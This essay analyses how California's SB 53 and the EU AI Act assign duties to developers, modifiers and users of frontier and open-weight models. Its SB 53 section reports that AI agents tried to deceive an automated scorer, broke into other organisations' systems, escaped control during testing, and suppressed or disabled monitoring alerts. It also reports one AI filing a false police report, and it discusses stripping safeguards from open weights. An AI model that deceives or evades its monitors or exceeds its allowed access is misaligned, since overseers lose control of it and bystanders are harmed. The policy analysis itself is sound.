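| Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers |
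| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large ones |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large ones |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large ones |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore addresses single-actor harm, and it doesn't cover the fraudster's bank letters, regardless of how many he sends.

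Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading laboratories it is a far smaller share. Bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent than the fine.

SB 53 mostly holds large developers to standards they write themselves. It lists subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities and protects unreleased weights, but lets the company choose its own thresholds and precautions. A company that promises a lot can therefore break the law more easily than one that promises little. Each company can also decide, within its framework, how much a model has to change before it needs a new report. A change to reward signals like the one behind GPT-4o's flattery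 might not require one.

The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned this feature. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The company told the magazine that it was "confident in our compliance". A regulator would know the intended meaning of safeguards it had written itself, but under SB 53 the developer writes them.

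*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the federal government set minimum standards and examine companies against them. An earlier version of the Californian bill would have required outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law requires none. Brookings presents the law's approach more favourably, as a way to collect evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development. Publication has already had some value, because the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct without asking the state for documents.

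ARI counts three states with laws that require safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take the same basic approach as California's law, but New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident rather than California's 15 days.

### SB 53 and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for days in July 2026, but it is unclear whether SB 53 required the company to report this. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody appears to have been hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

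There is a good argument that the attack qualified. The agents spent days trying to deceive an automated scorer, and OpenAI was testing their ability to hack rather than their honesty. But the scorer they feared did not exist, so a lawyer could argue that they subverted no actual control. A later disclosure fits the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

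When California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, the two claims reported in the press relied on older, more general laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim that unsafe testing was a public nuisance. Neither law depends on how much computing power a company has used. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures and let agents enter other organisations' systems. It also says the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

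The general laws may also give the state better remedies. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but SB 53 provides only for penalties. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. A court might, however, count a great many violations.

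No court had yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued five developers, including OpenAI, under the same consumer law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites further incidents, including one in which an AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

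### Who falls outside SB 53

SB 53 applies to open-weight models in principle. It defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so a large developer must assess and report on catastrophic risks before publishing a model's weights. Some users will predictably remove the safeguards, so an honest assessment would include the kind of test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss after training out its refusals. The law is much weaker after publication, because a developer has to report an incident only after discovering it and may never learn what someone has done with a downloaded copy.

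The compute threshold also misses some important models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters. If OpenAI trained it on 15 trillion tokens, Caputo's figure for leading models, the total would be about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, even if every token used every parameter. OpenAI could therefore publish a similar model today without a report under SB 53, although the company is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would avoid this, because it would also cover a company's smaller models.

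By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3 may not count as a frontier model in California, although it rivals the best American systems on some tests. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times Caputo's figure, to reach 10²⁶ operations. However, later stages of training would add to the total, and Moonshot may have used far more data than usual.

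If K3 did count, being based in Beijing would not exempt Moonshot, because SB 53 has no test of where a developer is based. But Moonshot would face no civil penalty if its revenue were below $500 million. If its revenue were higher, the Attorney General would still have to collect the money, which would be easier from a company with offices and customers in California than from one that only posts files for people to download.

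SB 53 is even less likely to cover people who modify models. A company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, the full 10²⁶ operations itself. When it adds a little training to somebody else's model, the operations it did not perform apparently do not count towards its total. Cursor, which built Composer 2 on an earlier Kimi model, would have no duties under SB 53 unless its own training reached that threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, and from 2027 a state agency must recommend changes to the definitions every year.

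### How the EU divides the work

The EU AI Act spreads responsibility along the chain from developer to user. Suppose Moonshot publishes a model, a Spanish software firm builds it into a program that summarises patients' notes, and a hospital in Madrid uses the program. The Act gives different duties to Moonshot as the provider of the model, the firm as the provider of an AI system, and the hospital as a deployer.

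The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a model provider. A model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give firms that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material.

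The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the Commission can designate other models. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. K3 would pass the 10²⁵ threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, so it is much more likely to face these stricter European duties than to fall under SB 53.

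The Act's duties for systems and deployers depend mainly on how the system is used. A high-risk system needs risk management, testing and a design that lets people oversee it. Its deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign someone competent to supervise it and keep the system's logs. These duties were not yet in force in December 2026. Whether a program that summarises patients' notes will count as high-risk depends partly on whether it is a medical device. That could depend on whether it only shortens the notes or suggests a treatment.

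If the hospital downloads the weights and builds its own summarising program, it may be the system's provider as well as its deployer. This fits Buytaert's principle that responsibility should go with control, because no software firm chose the instructions or tested the result. A free model can therefore leave a small clinic with more legal work than a paid service would.

A developer outside Europe is still responsible if it makes a model available there. Uploading the weights to Hugging Face does not pass that responsibility to Hugging Face. If Moonshot clearly excluded the European market and the Spanish firm used the model anyway, the Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider. Someone within reach of European law would then be responsible for the model. But the firm might struggle to describe training it had no part in, so a sensible firm would probably choose another model.

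The Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a far more serious threat than California's $1 million penalty. But outsiders may find European compliance harder to check. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that SB 53 requires developers to publish their model reports, whereas similar disclosures under the EU Act go to regulators.

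### What open-source models are excused from

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and information on its use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for firms that build on the model. If the provider is outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative there. The reasoning is that anyone can examine an open model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, because the weights reveal little about that material.

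The open-source exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. This limit is right, because being able to inspect a dangerous model does not make it less dangerous. K3 would probably not qualify anyway, because its licence requires some large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the Commission does not regard a licence with such restrictions as free and open-source. People who call a model "open" often mean only that they can download it, but that alone does not qualify a model for the exemption.

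### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU Act needs a threshold for when fine-tuning creates a new model with a new provider. If every change counted, the Commission would have to supervise the maker of every Qwen derivative, but if none did, a company could rebuild somebody else's model almost completely and have no duties as its provider.

The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This rule applies only to modifiers other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that when the original provider trains its model further, the result is still legally the same model, and the provider remains responsible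 for it.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, and the original developer trained it on 15 trillion.

Fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

One-third threshold: ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The company would have to do 5,000 times as much training before it became a provider. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the threshold comes to a third of the original tokens, or 5 trillion. Hardly anyone who adapts a model for a hospital or a bank will use that much text. The Commission accepts that few modifications met its test in 2025 and says the rule is mainly for the future.

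If a modifier does not know, and cannot reasonably estimate, how much computing the original took, the threshold for this model would be a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². That is 1/63 of the ordinary threshold but still about 80 times what the company used.

For most models, a modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

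### Does computing power measure the danger of a change?

Compute is a reasonable guide to how much new material a modifier has taught a model. Someone who trains a model on 5 trillion more tokens has probably given it abilities that the original developer never tested. Compute is also fairly easy to calculate, and using it as the measure spares thousands of small firms paperwork about harmless changes.

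The threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous a model has become, because the most worrying changes often add nothing new. A fraudster who strips out a model's safeguards will be thousands of times below the threshold. But a public broadcaster could train a model on 6 trillion tokens of translated news and become its provider without making it noticeably more dangerous.

The Commission has a better defence than these examples suggest. It justifies the threshold partly by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effect of many smaller modifications, including those that remove refusals. A developer of a systemic-risk model should therefore test what others could cheaply turn it into before publishing the weights. It makes sense to give the developer this job because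 it has the money and expertise and can still keep the weights private.

This works only if the developer does the job properly and comes under the stricter rules. A provider does not have to assess systemic risk for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations unless the Commission designates the model, even though a small model may have learned a dangerous skill from a larger one. The law treats the compute figure as a presumption, but Caputo expects it to become the practical cut-off because the EU's AI Office does not have the staff to examine every general-purpose model.

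The one-third test is also only indicative. The underlying standard is a significant change in the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model meets it. It would be better for the guidelines to say so explicitly, although they do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority on what the Act means. A rule for anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a systemic-risk model and distributes the result would cover far fewer people than a rule for all modifiers. Some would publish anonymously, but a repository that knew the rule could remove their files.

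Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights. The Commission says that control of the weights may help determine whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model. This is sensible because a developer that keeps the weights can inspect the training data and refuse to run the modified model.

### The hospital, the student and the fraudster

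| Party | Under SB 53 | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a leading hosted model | Reports, plus a safety framework if large | Full duties of a model provider |
| Developer that publishes a leading model's weights | The same | The same, with no open-source exemption |
| Someone who lightly fine-tunes those weights | No duties | Normally no duties as a model provider |
| Hospital | No duties | Duties if its system is high-risk, and more if it built the system |
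| Student revising for an exam | No duties | No duties for purely personal use |
| Fraudster | No duties | Nothing likely to stop him |

SB 53 leaves all three users to other laws, which it deliberately does not displace. If the hospital's program leaves a drug allergy out of a summary and nobody checks the original notes, an injured patient can sue the hospital for negligence. The hospital may have a claim against the firm that sold it the program, but if it built the program itself from free model weights, it may have nobody to claim against. In 2025, California's Attorney General issued advisories reminding health-care organisations that existing law applies to AI they develop, sell or use, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

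The student is more likely to need protection than regulation. At least eight states had sued OpenAI before California did, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children, given dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI is the obvious defendant in those suits because it runs the service. If the student were harmed by a model that an unknown person had altered and posted online, a lawyer would first have to identify that person.

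Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so the police can arrest him under existing law if they can identify him. His victims might also sue the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law already imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. A hosted provider that ignored repeated warnings about the fraudster's account could have trouble showing that it met this duty. The developer of an open model would not have seen his activity, so the victims would have to argue that publishing the weights was careless in itself. That is much harder to argue when the harm came from a convincing letter that he could have written by hand.

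The person who removed the safeguards from the fraudster's model may not be held responsible under any of these laws. If removing them took little computing power and he posted the modified model for anyone to use, he is far below the thresholds in both California and Europe, and prosecutors would usually have to show that he meant to help somebody commit a crime.
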